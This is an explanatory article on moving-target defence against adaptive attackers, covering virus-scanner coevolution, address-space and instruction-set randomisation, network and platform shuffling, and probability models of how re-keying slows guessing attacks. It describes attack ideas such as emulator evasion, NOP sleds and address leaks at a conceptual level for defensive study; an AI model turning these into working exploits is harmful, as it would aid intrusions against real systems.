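# Coevolution and moving-target defence in computer security against adaptive adversaries

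## How attackers and defenders adapt to one another

Moving-target defence is a family of computer-security techniques that repeatedly change properties of a system, such as its memory layout or network addresses, so that an attacker's knowledge of the system becomes outdated. It is meant to counter adaptive attackers, who know or learn how a defence works and change their attacks accordingly. It grew out of a longer history in which attackers and defenders studied each other and changed their methods in response. Computer viruses are an early example.

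### Viruses and virus scanners

The first file-infecting viruses for IBM-type PCs attached identical copies of themselves to one program after another. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997), by an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes what came next from the defenders' side. An analyst took each new virus apart and picked out a signature, a sequence of machine instructions that was unique to that virus and present in every copy. A scanner then searched files for all the signatures on its list.

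Virus writers turned to encryption. An encrypted virus consists of a short decryption routine and a scrambled body. Most encrypted viruses used a new key for each infection, so the body looked different every time. But the decryption routine stayed the same, so analysts began to take their signatures from it. Because these signatures were short, scanners were more likely to flag clean programs by mistake.

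Polymorphic viruses came next. They carry a "mutation engine" that writes a new decryption routine for each infection, with different instructions but the same function. Nachenberg estimated that the more complex engines could produce "billions of billions of billions" of routines, far too many for any list of signatures. For a time, antivirus companies wrote a separate detection program for each such virus, which could take days or months. They then developed a better method, generic decryption, in which the scanner runs the suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and waits for the virus to decrypt itself. The decrypted body is the same in every copy, so the scanner can detect it with an ordinary signature.

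Nachenberg foresaw how virus writers might respond. A simulation has to stop at some point, so a virus writer can pad the decryption routine with instructions that do nothing, and the simulation will end before the virus is decrypted. The writer can also use instructions specific to an older processor, which a simulator that imitates a newer one may not run correctly.

Attackers and defenders coevolve when each side's changes affect which changes would help the other. Encrypting a virus is useless until scanners search for signatures, and adding a simulated computer to a scanner is useless until virus writers produce polymorphic viruses. Malicious software also changes for other reasons. Nachenberg's later talk, *Computer Virus-AntiVirus Co-evolution*, traced new threats mainly to pressure from antivirus technology and the arrival of popular new computing platforms. The growing complexity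 of viruses is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that defences drove it.

Here the virus is the moving target, and the defender's knowledge goes out of date. Changing eventually failed to protect the virus because it still had to unpack the same body in order to run. Anyone who tries to protect a computer by changing it faces the same difficulty, since an opponent can learn whatever stays constant.

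### Adaptation during one attack, over years, and in the laboratory

"Adaptive" refers to several processes that run at very different speeds. The fastest takes place within a single attack. The attacker sends a probe, a single interaction meant to learn about the target or test an attack, and uses the response to adjust the next one. Software can make these adjustments. Hamlen's *Stealthy Software* described "reactively adaptive" malware that learns about antivirus defences and adapts to them in the wild without human help.

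Viruses adapted more slowly. A polymorphic virus varied its appearance, but not in response to the scanners it met. The population of viruses changed because virus writers saw which ones the scanners caught and wrote different ones. In a chapter of *Moving Target Defense II*, edited by Jajodia, Ghosh and colleagues (2013), Daniel Bilar, George Cybenko and John Murphy traced a similar exchange between the Conficker worm, a program that spread itself across networks, and the defences against it. They concluded that attackers and defenders are moving targets to each other.

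Researchers also test defences by playing the attacker. Kayacık, Zincir-Heywood and Heywood (2010), in *Can a good offense be a good defense*, used an artificial arms race to look for weaknesses in anomaly detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a computer's behaviour departs from normal. O'Reilly and Hemberg (2020) simulated entire contests between attackers and defenders over a network, modelled on biological arms races.

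Confusing these kinds of adaptation leads to bad inferences. Redrawing a defence's secret random values every hour hinders an attacker in the middle of an attack, because each change makes the results of earlier probes useless. It may do nothing about a shift over several years towards exploits that never depended on those values. A researcher who fails to break a defence in two weeks has learned what one person can do in that time, which is much less than the whole population of attackers can do in five years.

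### Why a target that stays the same favours the attacker

Zhuang (2015), in *A Theory for Understanding and Quantifying Moving Target Defense*, identified time as the attacker's advantage. Reconfiguring a company's network takes a lot of work, and business needs come before security, so administrators may leave a configuration unchanged for long periods. An attacker can then survey the network at leisure, choose which vulnerability to exploit and when, and afterwards keep a hidden way back in.

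The defender also commits first, so an attacker can get a copy of the software once it ships and practise on it in private. Jajodia and colleagues add that the attacker needs only one exploitable bug, while the defender must ensure that there are none and can usually block an exploit only after learning about it.

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, observed that an attack script developed on one machine is likely to work on thousands of others running the same system software. They argued that if attackers had to tailor each intrusion to one machine, only sites with high-value information would be worth attacking, and those sites could use stronger protection.

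Suppose an exploit costs *C* to develop and works on *n* machines, and breaking into each machine is worth *v* to the attacker. If the machines are identical, the attack is profitable when *nv* is greater than *C*, so even machines of almost no individual value are worth attacking if there are enough of them. If the machines differ, and adapting the finished exploit to each additional machine costs *c*, a machine is worth adding to the attack only if *v* is greater than *c*.

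How much protection diversity gives depends on *c*, which Forrest and colleagues expected to be high. If a script can find the right variant in a few tries, *c* is close to zero and diversity helps very little.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and what it asks of a test

Cryptographers have long assumed that the opponent will find out how a system works. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, named after the nineteenth-century writer on military ciphers Auguste Kerckhoffs, a system should remain secure when the attacker knows everything about its design and lacks only the key. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) gives the popular version, "there is no security by obscurity", and the maxim of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that "the enemy knows the system".

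Forrest and colleagues responded to the objection that a defence which works by confusing the attacker relies on the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs warned against. They wrote that distrust of secret algorithms is justified, because such algorithms often turn out to have serious flaws once revealed, but that whole systems always depend on keeping something secret, if only a password or a private key. Randomising the incidental details of a program adds secrets of this kind automatically. An exploit depends on those details, but a properly working program does not. The design can be public, with the random draw serving as the key.

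Randomisation is a good defence if the random choice is hard to guess. The usual measure is entropy, the attacker's uncertainty about the choice in bits. An entropy of *N* bits corresponds to 2^*N* equally likely values.

Their own trial shows how much the result depends on the test. They altered gcc, a widely used compiler, so that the programs it produced set aside an extra 8 to 64 bytes of memory, chosen at random in steps of 8, with each larger buffer. They then ran a known exploit against lpr, the Unix printing program. The exploit fed lpr more text than its buffer could hold, so that the excess overwrote the return address, the stored value that determines where the processor goes when a function ends. With the padding in place, the excess missed the return address and the exploit failed. The padding made a negligible difference to processor time on the two programs they measured and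 increased stack use by roughly 10 to 15 per cent.

The defence stopped the attack, but Forrest and colleagues used a static attack set with one member, a known exploit that they replayed unchanged after altering the target. One padded buffer has only eight possible sizes, or 3 bits of entropy, so an attacker who had read the paper could try all eight. The attacker would need to correct little else because, as Forrest and colleagues pointed out, the padding left a copy of the attack code at a highly predictable address. They offered the trial as an initial demonstration and proposed to randomise more, and it should not be read as a measurement of security.

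In a test that respects Kerckhoffs's principle, the defender settles the design first. The tester then gives the attacker that design, including the source code and the timing of any changes, and withholds only the current random values. The attacker builds an attack for this specific defence. The tester must also state the attack budget, meaning the queries, computation, time or money the attacker may use, because the budget usually determines whether guessing can succeed. The exceptions are extremes such as 3 bits of randomness, which any attacker can guess, or 300, which none can. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, by Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight, similarly assumes an attacker who starts with a vulnerability unknown to the defender and lacks only the random key.

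### From program evolution to moving-target defence

*Toward Proactive, Adaptive Defense* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) traces the roots of moving-target defence to 1970s research on fault tolerance, which aimed to protect against accidents. That research included N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that they will not make the same mistakes.

Cohen (1993), in *Operating system protection through program evolution*, argued that attacks succeed largely because of "the static nature of defense, and the dynamic nature of attack" (quoted in University of Auckland lecture slides of the same title). He proposed automatically generating equivalent versions of a program, so that an attacker who defeats one version may have to start again on the next. Two programs are equivalent if the same sequence of inputs always produces the same sequence of outputs.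 Reordering instructions, substituting variables, inserting junk code or encoding the whole program can produce an equivalent. A polymorphic virus's mutation engine changes its decryption routine in much the same way, so Cohen was in effect proposing that defenders use a virus writers' technique.

Forrest and colleagues drew a similar idea from biology four years later, apparently independently, since they do not cite Cohen and knew of no security system that had adopted the principle. Evans and colleagues credit them with the idea of generating diverse variants automatically, although Cohen's work came first. Forrest and colleagues contributed a workable rule for where to put the variation, which was to randomise any behaviour that the programming language leaves arbitrary. They preferred to make the change late, when the program loads, because that takes less work than compiling a separate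 version for every machine and far less than asking developers to write several. Address-space randomisation, which shuffles where a program's parts sit in memory, became the most widely deployed technique of this type.

They also acknowledged that many exploitable holes lie entirely within the behaviour that the language defines, so variation outside it will not close them. Variation can also break legitimate programs that have accidentally come to rely on an arbitrary detail.

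Diversity of this kind can still be static. If a machine's secret values never change, a patient attacker can probe it until they discover them. Moving-target defence adds re-randomisation, which replaces these values with new random ones while the system is in use.

The name "moving-target defence" came into official use in the United States. In October 2008 the government launched a National Cyber Leap Year, a search for ways to "change the game" in security. It drew 238 responses. Officials at the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program (NITRD), which coordinates such research across federal agencies, sorted them into five themes, including moving-target defence, which had the slogan "Attacks only work once if at all". Participants discussed the themes at a summit in Arlington, Virginia, on 17–19 August 2009, and NITRD's *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009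 Co-Chairs' Report*, dated 16 September 2009, has a chapter under the name moving-target defence. By 2010 NITRD was presenting the theme with a milder slogan, "Providing resilience through agility". The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a strategic plan for federal cybersecurity research in *Federal Cybersecurity R&D Strategic Plan Released* in December 2011, and Jajodia and colleagues count moving-target defence among the plan's four main thrusts.

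The 2009 slogan for moving-target defence raised high expectations. Soon afterwards, Evans and colleagues wrote that the idea was appealing but that its effect on security was poorly understood. They argued that the real benefits are often "much less significant than one would expect".

### Where the biological comparison holds

Much of this vocabulary comes from biology, and part of the comparison is sound. A disease does more harm in a population whose members share the same weakness, and Forrest and colleagues cited animal breeding programmes and the Morris worm as examples. The worm spread across the internet in 1988, and investigators noticed soon afterwards that it could infect only a few types of machine. Attackers and defenders also press each other to adapt, as the history of computer viruses shows.

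The source of the variation differs, however. Biological mutation is blind, and most mutants die. Nachenberg pointed out that a computer virus could not survive that way, since a randomly altered copy would most likely crash its host program and give itself away, so virus writers engineered the variation. In 2008, the conference paper *Darwin inside the machines* still treated malware that adapts to new defences without human involvement as hypothetical.

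Human attackers can also plan by reading about a defence and preparing for it before they meet it, whereas a pathogen can adapt only after exposure. They also copy one another. The lpr exploit, for example, came from Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could get it the day it was posted. A simulated attacker that varies at random and keeps whatever works may therefore be a poor model of a person who has read the source code.

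Attackers who expect a poor return may also give up or choose another target. Forrest and colleagues were counting on this when they hoped to make most machines not worth attacking. A defence can therefore succeed without being unbreakable. These choices also make field records harder to interpret, since a month with few attacks on a defended system may mean only that attackers were targeting other systems.

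### The kinds of evidence

Some researchers who study defences against adaptive opponents calculate the odds of a successful attack from a probability model, while others treat attacker and defender as players in a game and solve for the best strategies. Some simulate attackers and defenders that evolve together. Others publish attacks on defences already in use, run experiments on test networks, or examine records of what real attackers did. The newest work is adaptive testing of AI systems, in which researchers study how an image classifier, malware detector or language model is defended and then design new attacks on it.

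The attackers in these cases differ in how freely they can adapt. An attacker in a model can do only what the modeller wrote down, while a real intruder can do anything but seldom leaves a complete record of what they did. The trial with lpr left open whether the defence still works after the attacker has adapted to it, and the same question applies to all of this evidence.

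## What moving-target defences change, how and when

The designer of a moving-target defence must decide what to change, how to choose each new state and when to switch. Cho and colleagues organise their survey around these questions, as do Sengupta, Chowdhary and colleagues (2019) in *A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*.

A moving-target defence disrupts only attacks that depend on the property it changes. *Finding Focus in the Blur of Moving-Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues, 2014) sorts the techniques by the layer of the system they change: a program's data, its code, its runtime environment (the memory and instructions that the operating system presents to it), its platform (the operating system and hardware), or the network.

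### Memory addresses

A running program keeps its code and data in several regions of memory. The program image holds the program's own code, and libraries hold code that it shares with other programs. The stack holds the working data of unfinished functions, and the heap holds data that the program creates as it runs. An attacker who can exploit a bug to overwrite memory usually wants to send the processor to a useful piece of code, which requires knowing its address. Attackers could once find this address in their own copy of the program, because it was the same on every machine that ran the software.

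Address-space layout randomisation (ASLR) varies the memory addresses a program uses. PaX, the first implementation for Linux, draws a random offset for each large region of memory when a program starts and adds it to the region's starting address. The program can still find its own code and data, but an exploit that contains an old address sends the processor to the wrong place, which usually crashes the program. The defence relies on keeping the offsets secret, and drawing new ones invalidates any addresses the attacker has learned.

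PaX does not change the arrangement inside each region. An attacker who overflows one field of a record to change another needs to know only the distance between them, which stays the same. Some versions of ASLR also shuffle the order of variables and put random padding between objects. Evans and colleagues note that this requires a deeper analysis of the program, whereas the system can move whole regions without changing the program file.

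### Instructions and data

Some attackers place their own machine instructions in a program's memory, for example by sending them as input, and then redirect the processor to them. Instruction-set randomisation gives each program a private encoding of its instructions, so that code from outside will not run correctly.

RISE, a system by Barrantes and colleagues, generates a sequence of random bytes when it loads a program. It combines these bytes with the program's code by exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two bytes bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The program then runs in an emulator, software that imitates a processor, which applies the same random bytes again just before each instruction runs. This second XOR restores the original code. For example, 10110010 XOR 01101100 gives 11011110, and 11011110 XOR 01101100 gives 10110010. Injected code has skipped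 the first XOR, so the emulator's XOR scrambles it.

An attacker needs the secret random bytes to write instructions that will decode correctly, and changing the bytes makes the old ones useless. XOR is fast but weak, because anyone who knows an original instruction and can read its encoded form can combine the two to recover the random bytes. Hu and colleagues instead encrypted program code in 128-bit blocks with AES, a standard cipher. Neither version affects an attacker who reuses the program's own instructions instead of injecting new ones, because the existing instructions are already correctly encoded.

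Data randomisation applies the same idea to what a program stores. PointGuard, an early example, encodes pointers, the stored addresses a program uses to find data or code, and decodes them only when loading them into the processor. An attacker can still overwrite a pointer, but cannot choose the address it decodes to without the key. Cadar and colleagues extended the method to other data, using different random masks for different classes of object. If a write runs past the end of one object into an object of another class, the program decodes the written data with the wrong mask and gets garbage. Changing the key would make a stolen one useless, but the program would first have to re-encode everything stored under the old key.

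### Network addresses and paths

Collins, in *A Cost-Based Mechanism for Evaluating the Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, describes network defences in terms of tags, assets and lookup protocols. An asset is a machine, a tag is a label such as its IP address, and a lookup protocol connects the two, as the Domain Name System (DNS) does when it turns names into IP addresses. The defender reassigns the tags and keeps the current assignment secret. An attacker needs a machine's current tag to reach it, and each reassignment makes earlier network scans out of date.

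To slow worms that carry a "hit list" of addresses to infect, Antonatos and colleagues modified the server that lends IP addresses to machines so that each loan was short and a new address followed. Random host mutation, which Sengupta and colleagues describe, gives machines virtual addresses drawn at random from a range and reassigns them all at each change.

Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016) observed in *Moving Target Techniques* that DNS may undo the benefit of changing addresses, because an attacker who can query it will get the new address. The method suits machines whose users the defender already knows, rather than public web servers, which everyone must be able to find easily. Changing addresses also does little against attacks in which the victim makes the connection, such as by visiting a malicious website.

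A defender can also vary the path that traffic takes. In a design that Sengupta and colleagues describe, the administrator chooses at random among the possible paths between two points and keeps the current path secret. An attack that works only if a packet crosses a particular link then needs much more traffic, which makes the attacker easier to notice. A map of the network drawn from earlier traffic also becomes unreliable.

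### Platforms

An exploit usually works on one combination of operating system and processor. Talent, a system by Okhravi and others, moves a running application among machines with different combinations. The developer compiles the application for each type of processor. At each move, Talent saves the application's state in a platform-independent format, and the application resumes from it on the new machine. The attacker must know which platform is in use and have an exploit for it. A move makes that exploit useless and can remove the attacker's foothold.

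Moving an application's state is difficult because it includes open files, user input and incoming network traffic still in transit, all of which must arrive intact. If an attacker has tampered with the state, a complete transfer may carry the compromise over.

Migration can also make an attack easier. An attacker who needs control of the application for only a few seconds can use a single exploit and wait for the application to reach the vulnerable platform. Moving among three platforms then gives that attacker three places to look for a bug instead of one. An attacker who needs control for hours may need an exploit for every platform in the pool. Migration also has no effect on flaws in the application's own logic, because they move with it to every platform. One example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an input field.

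### How a defence chooses its next state

Sengupta and colleagues define the movement rule as a function that takes the system's past configurations and returns the next one. They argue that the function must be random, because an attacker can learn a deterministic rule by watching it long enough.

Cho and colleagues distinguish three operations. Shuffling rearranges settings such as IP addresses, diversity replaces a component with a different implementation that does the same job, and redundancy adds copies of a component. The three work best together. Shuffling achieves little if there are only one or two kinds of software to choose from, and many copies with the same weakness may give an attacker more ways in.

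The number of usable states varies greatly. An operating system can choose among millions of memory offsets with almost no overhead, but few applications run on more than a handful of platforms. A uniform choice among three platforms has an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Incompatibility between components reduces the number further. Zhu and Başar modelled a system as several layers, each with alternative technologies, and had to pick out the compatible combinations by hand.

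Choosing the next configuration uniformly at random may not be best. Sengupta and colleagues describe an early design in which the defender tries to make consecutive configurations as different as possible while losing little performance. This makes an exploit less likely to survive a move, but it leaves the defender fewer configurations to choose from. If the defender always moves to the most dissimilar one, an attacker who knows the rule can predict the move.

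### When the change comes

The simplest schedule is to make changes at a fixed interval. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the attacker is assumed to know the interval, and can start right after a change to have the most time before the next one. If the interval is random, the attacker can't be sure how much time is left. Both schedules add overhead even when no one is attacking, and shorter intervals add more. How much shorter intervals improve security depends on the attack, and can be analysed with the probability models.

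A defence can instead move in response to an event, such as an alert from an intrusion detector. This avoids unnecessary changes but depends on the attacker being noticed. Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues (2014), in *On the Challenges of Effective Movement*, warned that an attacker who only observes may give no sign until the attack begins, when it may be too late to move. With a hybrid schedule, the defence moves early after an alert but also has a maximum interval between moves, in case the detector misses something.

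Some events can usefully trigger a change even without a detector. A wrong guess at an instruction-set key generally crashes the program, so RISE draws new key bytes after each crash, and the failed guess doesn't help the attacker make the next one. Another early proposal, by Kc and colleagues, changed the encoding only when someone recompiled the program, so an attacker could use what each guess revealed to make the next. At the other extreme, *Adelie* (2022) continuously re-randomises the memory addresses of Linux drivers while they run.

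### Whether a single random draw counts as movement

Researchers disagree about how much change makes a target "moving". Evans and colleagues call a defence with one random key "static diversity" and reserve "dynamic diversity" for defences that replace the key while the service runs. Ordinary ASLR is static by that standard, but Hobson and colleagues count it as a moving-target technique because the layout changes each time a program starts. The difference matters in practice because a program opened every morning gets a new layout each day, while a server that runs for a year keeps the same one throughout.

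Definitions also differ on whether running several variants of a program side by side counts as moving-target defence. The Reverse Stack technique runs two copies of a program on the same input, one with a stack that grows upwards in memory and one with a stack that grows downwards. An overflow tends to damage different data in each, so a monitor that compares the copies can detect the attack. Hobson and colleagues excluded this technique because its benefit comes from monitoring and nothing changes over time. Earlier the same year, four of these five researchers had used a broader definition in a paper by Okhravi and colleagues, which listed Reverse Stack among notable moving-target techniques.

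The narrower definition is more useful for judging evidence. Reverse Stack has no secret that can go out of date. The attacker may know both variants exactly, but must still find one input that corrupts both in the same way. Entropy and frequency of change, the usual measures of a moving target, are poor measures of how hard this is.

Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer use "spatial diversity" for differences between machines and "temporal diversity" for changes in one machine over time. A company that gives each machine its own permanent variant of a program has only spatial diversity.

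### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

Hobson and colleagues proposed three conditions for effective movement and expressed them in terms of information theory. They divided the attack surface, the parts of a system through which an attacker can act on it, into a static part *S* and a dynamic part *D*.

The conditions use two quantities. The entropy of a random variable *X* is

*H(X)* = −Σ *p(x)* log₂ *p(x)*,

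where *p(x)* is the probability that *X* takes the value *x*, and the sum runs over all its values. The mutual information of *X* and *Y* is

*I(X;Y)* = Σ Σ *p(x,y)* log₂ [*p(x,y)* / (*p(x)p(y)*)],

where *p(x,y)* is the probability that *X* is *x* and *Y* is *y* together. It measures how many bits of uncertainty about *X* disappear, on average, when someone learns *Y*. It is zero when the two are independent.

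**Coverage** requires that the fixed part of the system, *S*, reveals nothing about the moving part, *D* (*I(D;S)* = 0), and that *S* alone is not exploitable. Both conditions are necessary, since a system that never moves satisfies the first trivially. The share of the system that moves would be a poor measure of coverage, because a defence could move half the attack surface and still fail completely if an attacker could learn from the other half where everything was. Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing, because an attacker who can reach their goal through one fixed component will ignore the rest.

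**Unpredictability** requires *H(D)* ≫ 0. How large *H(D)* must be depends on the threat model, the description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

**Timeliness** requires that what the attacker has observed is useless by the time the attack is complete. If the attacker last observes the system at time *t₀* and needs time *T* to complete the attack, then *I(D(t₀+T); D(τ))* must be 0 for every *τ* ≤ *t₀*. The system must therefore move after the last observation and before the attack is complete.

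This formula is slightly weaker than Hobson and colleagues' explanation, which refers to the whole history of the system. Suppose a defence has two possible states. It picks its first and second states by coin flips, and its third according to whether those two matched. The third state is independent of each earlier one taken separately, so the formula holds, but anyone who saw both can predict it. The condition should require independence from all past states taken together.

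### The three conditions applied to ASLR

ASLR is meant mainly to stop code-reuse attacks, so the relevant attack surface is all the executable code. Many Linux programs in 2014 failed the coverage condition because some of their code did not move. The system moved the stack, heap and libraries, but it could move the program image only if the developer had compiled it as a position-independent executable, and many had not. The image then stayed at a fixed address and often contained enough code for an attack. Windows had a similar problem with widely used libraries whose developers had not turned randomisation on.

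Unpredictability varies by region. Okhravi and colleagues gave these figures in 2014:

| Region | 64-bit Linux | Windows 8, high-entropy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Stack | 22 bits (about 4.2 million positions) | 33 bits (about 8.6 billion) |
| Heap | 13 bits (8,192) | 24 bits (about 16.8 million) |
| Libraries | 28 bits (about 268 million) | 19 bits (524,288) |
| Program image | 28 bits if position-independent, otherwise 0 | 17 bits (131,072) |

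*Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) lists the same Linux values for the stack, heap and libraries, and may have taken them from the older work. For macOS, it lists 16 bits for the stack and libraries and 14 for the heap. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own form of ASLR. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) puts the entropy of the kernel's virtual offset at no more than 9 bits, or 512 positions.

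These figures can overstate the protection. Linux generally loads libraries in a fixed order at fixed distances from each other, so an attacker who finds one can work out where the rest are. In the notation above, the mutual information between the positions of two libraries is the full 28 bits. Pointers between regions also weaken the protection. If the heap contains a pointer to a library, an attacker can locate the heap among 8,192 positions and read the pointer instead of searching the library's 268 million possible positions.

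*H(D)* should measure uncertainty about what the attacker needs to know, which may be a small part of what the defence randomises. In a related defence proposed by Jackson and colleagues, for example, a compiler inserts a do-nothing instruction, called a NOP, before each real instruction with a set probability. Hobson and colleagues calculate that at a probability of one half, a program of 1,000 instructions has 2^1000 equally likely variants and an entropy of 1,000 bits. They add that this matters less if the attacker needs only one instruction, especially an early one. The position of the thousandth instruction depends only on how many NOPs come before it. That number follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 16, so its entropy is only about 6 bits. An attacker who guesses 500 will be right about 2.5 per cent of the time.

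Standard ASLR most clearly fails the timeliness condition. The system chooses the memory layout when the program starts, but an attacker can learn an address while the program is running by exploiting a separate bug that reveals memory contents. That address stays valid until the program restarts. To meet the condition, the system would have to re-randomise the layout between the leak and the attacker's next step.

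Hobson and colleagues considered poor timeliness the greatest flaw in existing techniques. Timeliness is also harder to assess than unpredictability, because the tester has to identify every point at which an attacker might observe the system. A defence that changes on a timer can look timely even if the changes are unrelated to those points. It is often easy to decide whether a defence meets each condition, but Hobson and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how far it falls short.

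### What movement costs

Changing addresses can interrupt legitimate users. A network connection normally depends on the addresses at both ends, so changing one during a download will break the connection unless the defence keeps the old address working until the download finishes. Very frequent changes of any kind may degrade a service or make it unavailable.

Moving-target defences vary widely in the computing resources they use. ASLR adds almost no overhead, while running and comparing two variants of a program at least doubles processor, memory and input/output use. Instruction-set randomisation stops injected code from running, but it is slow without hardware support. Most processors can already stop such code by marking memory as non-executable, so there is less reason to accept the delay.

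Hobson and colleagues suggest a ceiling on the acceptable overhead of a randomising defence. SoftBound + CETS gives C programs complete memory safety at an average performance overhead of 116 per cent. A randomising defence offers only a probability of protection, so a defender willing to accept that much overhead would do better to choose complete memory safety. In practice, they argue, a defence that adds more than a few percentage points of overhead is unlikely to be widely adopted.

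Variation also makes software harder to maintain. If every user has a different version of a program, developers may struggle to reproduce the errors users report. Administrators can no longer check that a program is genuine by comparing it with a single known copy. Compiler-based methods need the source code, which customers of commercial software seldom have.

Components that depend on each other have to change together. Many programs, including web browsers, generate code while they run, and each generator needs its own randomising step or its output will remain predictable. One version of instruction-set randomisation left certain short sequences unencoded, which reduced its coverage but let Linux continue to deliver signals, the messages that interrupt a running program. Extra data formats need code to read them, and platform migration needs code to manage the moves, so both give attackers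 more software to search for bugs.

Farris and Cybenko asked cyber-defence experts to assess the costs and effectiveness of 39 techniques. Cho and colleagues report that address-space and instruction-set randomisation came out best overall and network randomisation worst. The experts judged effectiveness only by how much work a technique would add for the attacker.

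## Probability models of how much movement slows an attacker

Changing a system's secrets more often uses more of the defender's resources, and probability models can estimate how much security this adds. In 2011 Evans and colleagues built such a model for defences like address-space and instruction-set randomisation.

The defender in this model runs a service *S* with at least one vulnerability, known to the attacker but not to the defender. The defender draws a secret key *k* at random and runs a transformed version of the service, *S_k*, which treats legitimate inputs as *S* would. An exploit written for *S* fails against *S_k*, but an attacker who knows *k* can adapt it. The attacker probes the service to learn about *k*, constructs an exploit for that key and launches it. The exploit then takes time *t_e* to compromise the server. If the defender redraws *k* before that time is up, the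 exploit no longer matches the key in use.

### Guessing the whole key

Suppose the key is one of *N* equally likely values (*N* counts keys here, not bits), and a wrong guess tells the attacker only that this value is wrong. If the key is fixed, the attacker can cross off each wrong value. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere on the list, so the average number of guesses is

(1 + 2 + … + *N*)/*N* = (*N* + 1)/2.

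If the defender draws a new key after every guess, crossing off values is pointless, because one that was wrong a moment ago may now be right. Each guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*. Let *E* be the average number of guesses. The attacker always makes one guess and, with probability 1 − 1/*N*, is then back at the start, so

*E* = 1 + (1 − 1/*N*)*E*, which gives *E* = *N*.

Even the fastest possible movement therefore less than doubles the attacker's work. Adding one bit of entropy, which doubles the number of possible keys, would increase that work slightly more.

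On 32-bit machines, PaX gave the region that holds shared libraries 16 bits of entropy, so *N* was 65,536. The attacker needs about 32,769 guesses on average if the key is fixed and 65,536 if it changes after every guess. An attacker who makes 65,536 guesses is certain to succeed against a fixed key, while the probability against a changing key is 1 − (1 − 1/65,536)^65,536, or about 63 per cent. After only 1,000 guesses, the probabilities are almost the same, at 1.53 per cent for a fixed key and 1.51 per cent for a changing one.

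Attackers can also reduce the number of possibilities with a "NOP sled", a run of do-nothing instructions placed in front of the attack code so that a jump to any of them leads to the code. Evans and colleagues calculate that a 127-byte sled makes about 128 addresses work equally well, which removes up to 7 bits of entropy. That would reduce 65,536 possibilities to 512. The attacker would then need an average of about 257 guesses with a fixed key and 512 with a changing one, so movement would still only double the number of guesses.

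### Confirming the key in pieces

Movement helps far more if the attacker learns the key gradually. For example, a key may have four bytes, each with 256 possible values, and the attacker may be able to test one byte at a time and tell when it is right. If the key is fixed, each byte takes 128.5 guesses on average, so the whole key takes about 514 and never more than 1,024. If the defender redraws all four bytes after each probe, a confirmed byte is useless by the time the attacker tests the next. The attacker must then guess all four at once, which takes 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, guesses on average, more than eight million times as many as for the fixed key.

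Few services could change keys after every message, so Evans and colleagues considered a defender who redraws the key after every *m* probes. An attacker who has not confirmed all the pieces by then has to start again. For a key of *b* pieces with *s* possible values each, and *m* no larger than *s*, the chance of finishing within one period is

*P(m)* = C(*m*, *b*)/*s*^*b*,

where C(*m*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose which *b* of the *m* probes are the successful ones. The chance of success within *j* periods is 1 − (1 − *P(m)*)^*j*. For the four-byte key, this gives:

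| Defender redraws the key | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Average probes to success |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 514 |
| Every 100 probes | 0.9% | about 109,500 |
| Every 50 probes | 0.1% | about 930,000 |
| Every 25 probes | 0.01% | about 8.5 million |

Each time the defender halves the interval between redraws, the attacker's work increases eight- or ninefold. Evans and colleagues still called redrawing every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because the attacker's chance of success soon passes 90 per cent.

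How soon the attacker succeeds depends on how fast they can send probes. Evans and colleagues cite an implementation that redraws instruction-set keys every 100 milliseconds, at an average overhead of 14 per cent. An attacker who sends 1,000 probes a second can try 100 per key and succeeds in just under two minutes on average. At 250 probes a second, the attacker can try 25 per key and needs more than nine hours. Limiting requests to a quarter of the original rate therefore makes this attack take about 300 times as long, whereas an attack on a fixed key would take four times as long.

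### When the attacker's knowledge accumulates

These examples suggest that movement helps when an attacker must gather knowledge over many steps and still needs the earliest knowledge at the end. The other attacks that Evans and colleagues analysed fit this rule. In a circumvention attack, the exploit does not depend on anything the key alters, so changing the key has no effect. In a deputy attack, the attacker tricks the program into applying the secret transformation to the attacker's own input. The program always has the current key, so changing it doesn't help either.

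A probing attack may reveal the whole secret in one response, so drawing a new secret helps only if it happens between that response and the exploit. Software can construct the exploit automatically, so Evans and colleagues estimate this interval at about two network round trips.

Combining defences can also stop an attacker from confirming a secret in pieces. Evans and colleagues give the example of address randomisation with 24 bits of entropy and an instruction-set key that an attacker could otherwise test one byte at a time. If a mistake in either crashes the server, the attacker cannot tell which guess was wrong and must get all 32 bits right together. Testing the two separately would take at most 2²⁴ + 2⁸ guesses, hardly more than for the address alone. The combination adds no protection against attacks that reuse the program's own code.

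### Markov chains and security capacity

*Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense Games* (Maleki, Valizadeh and colleagues, 2016) proposed a framework that models many kinds of moving-target defence as Markov chains, in which a system changes state with probabilities that depend only on its current state. In each time step the defender moves with probability *λ*, the attacker moves with probability *μ*, or neither does. The attacker wins by reaching one particular state, in which it knows enough to launch a successful attack.

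Let *π* be the long-run share of time the chain spends in the winning state. Maleki and colleagues proved that the probability of the attacker winning within the first *T* steps is at most *Tπ* if the attacker starts from the least favourable state. The bound holds because a chain that began in its long-run distribution would spend an average of *Tπ* of the first *T* steps in the winning state, and the chance of being there at least once cannot exceed that average. Starting from the least favourable state instead cannot raise that chance.

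The security capacity of a defence is defined as −log₂ *π*, in bits. A defence with a capacity of 30 bits gives an attacker at most a 2⁻¹⁰ chance, about one in a thousand, of winning within 2²⁰ steps. The result can also be stated in terms of the attacker's spending, for cases where the attack is limited by money rather than time.

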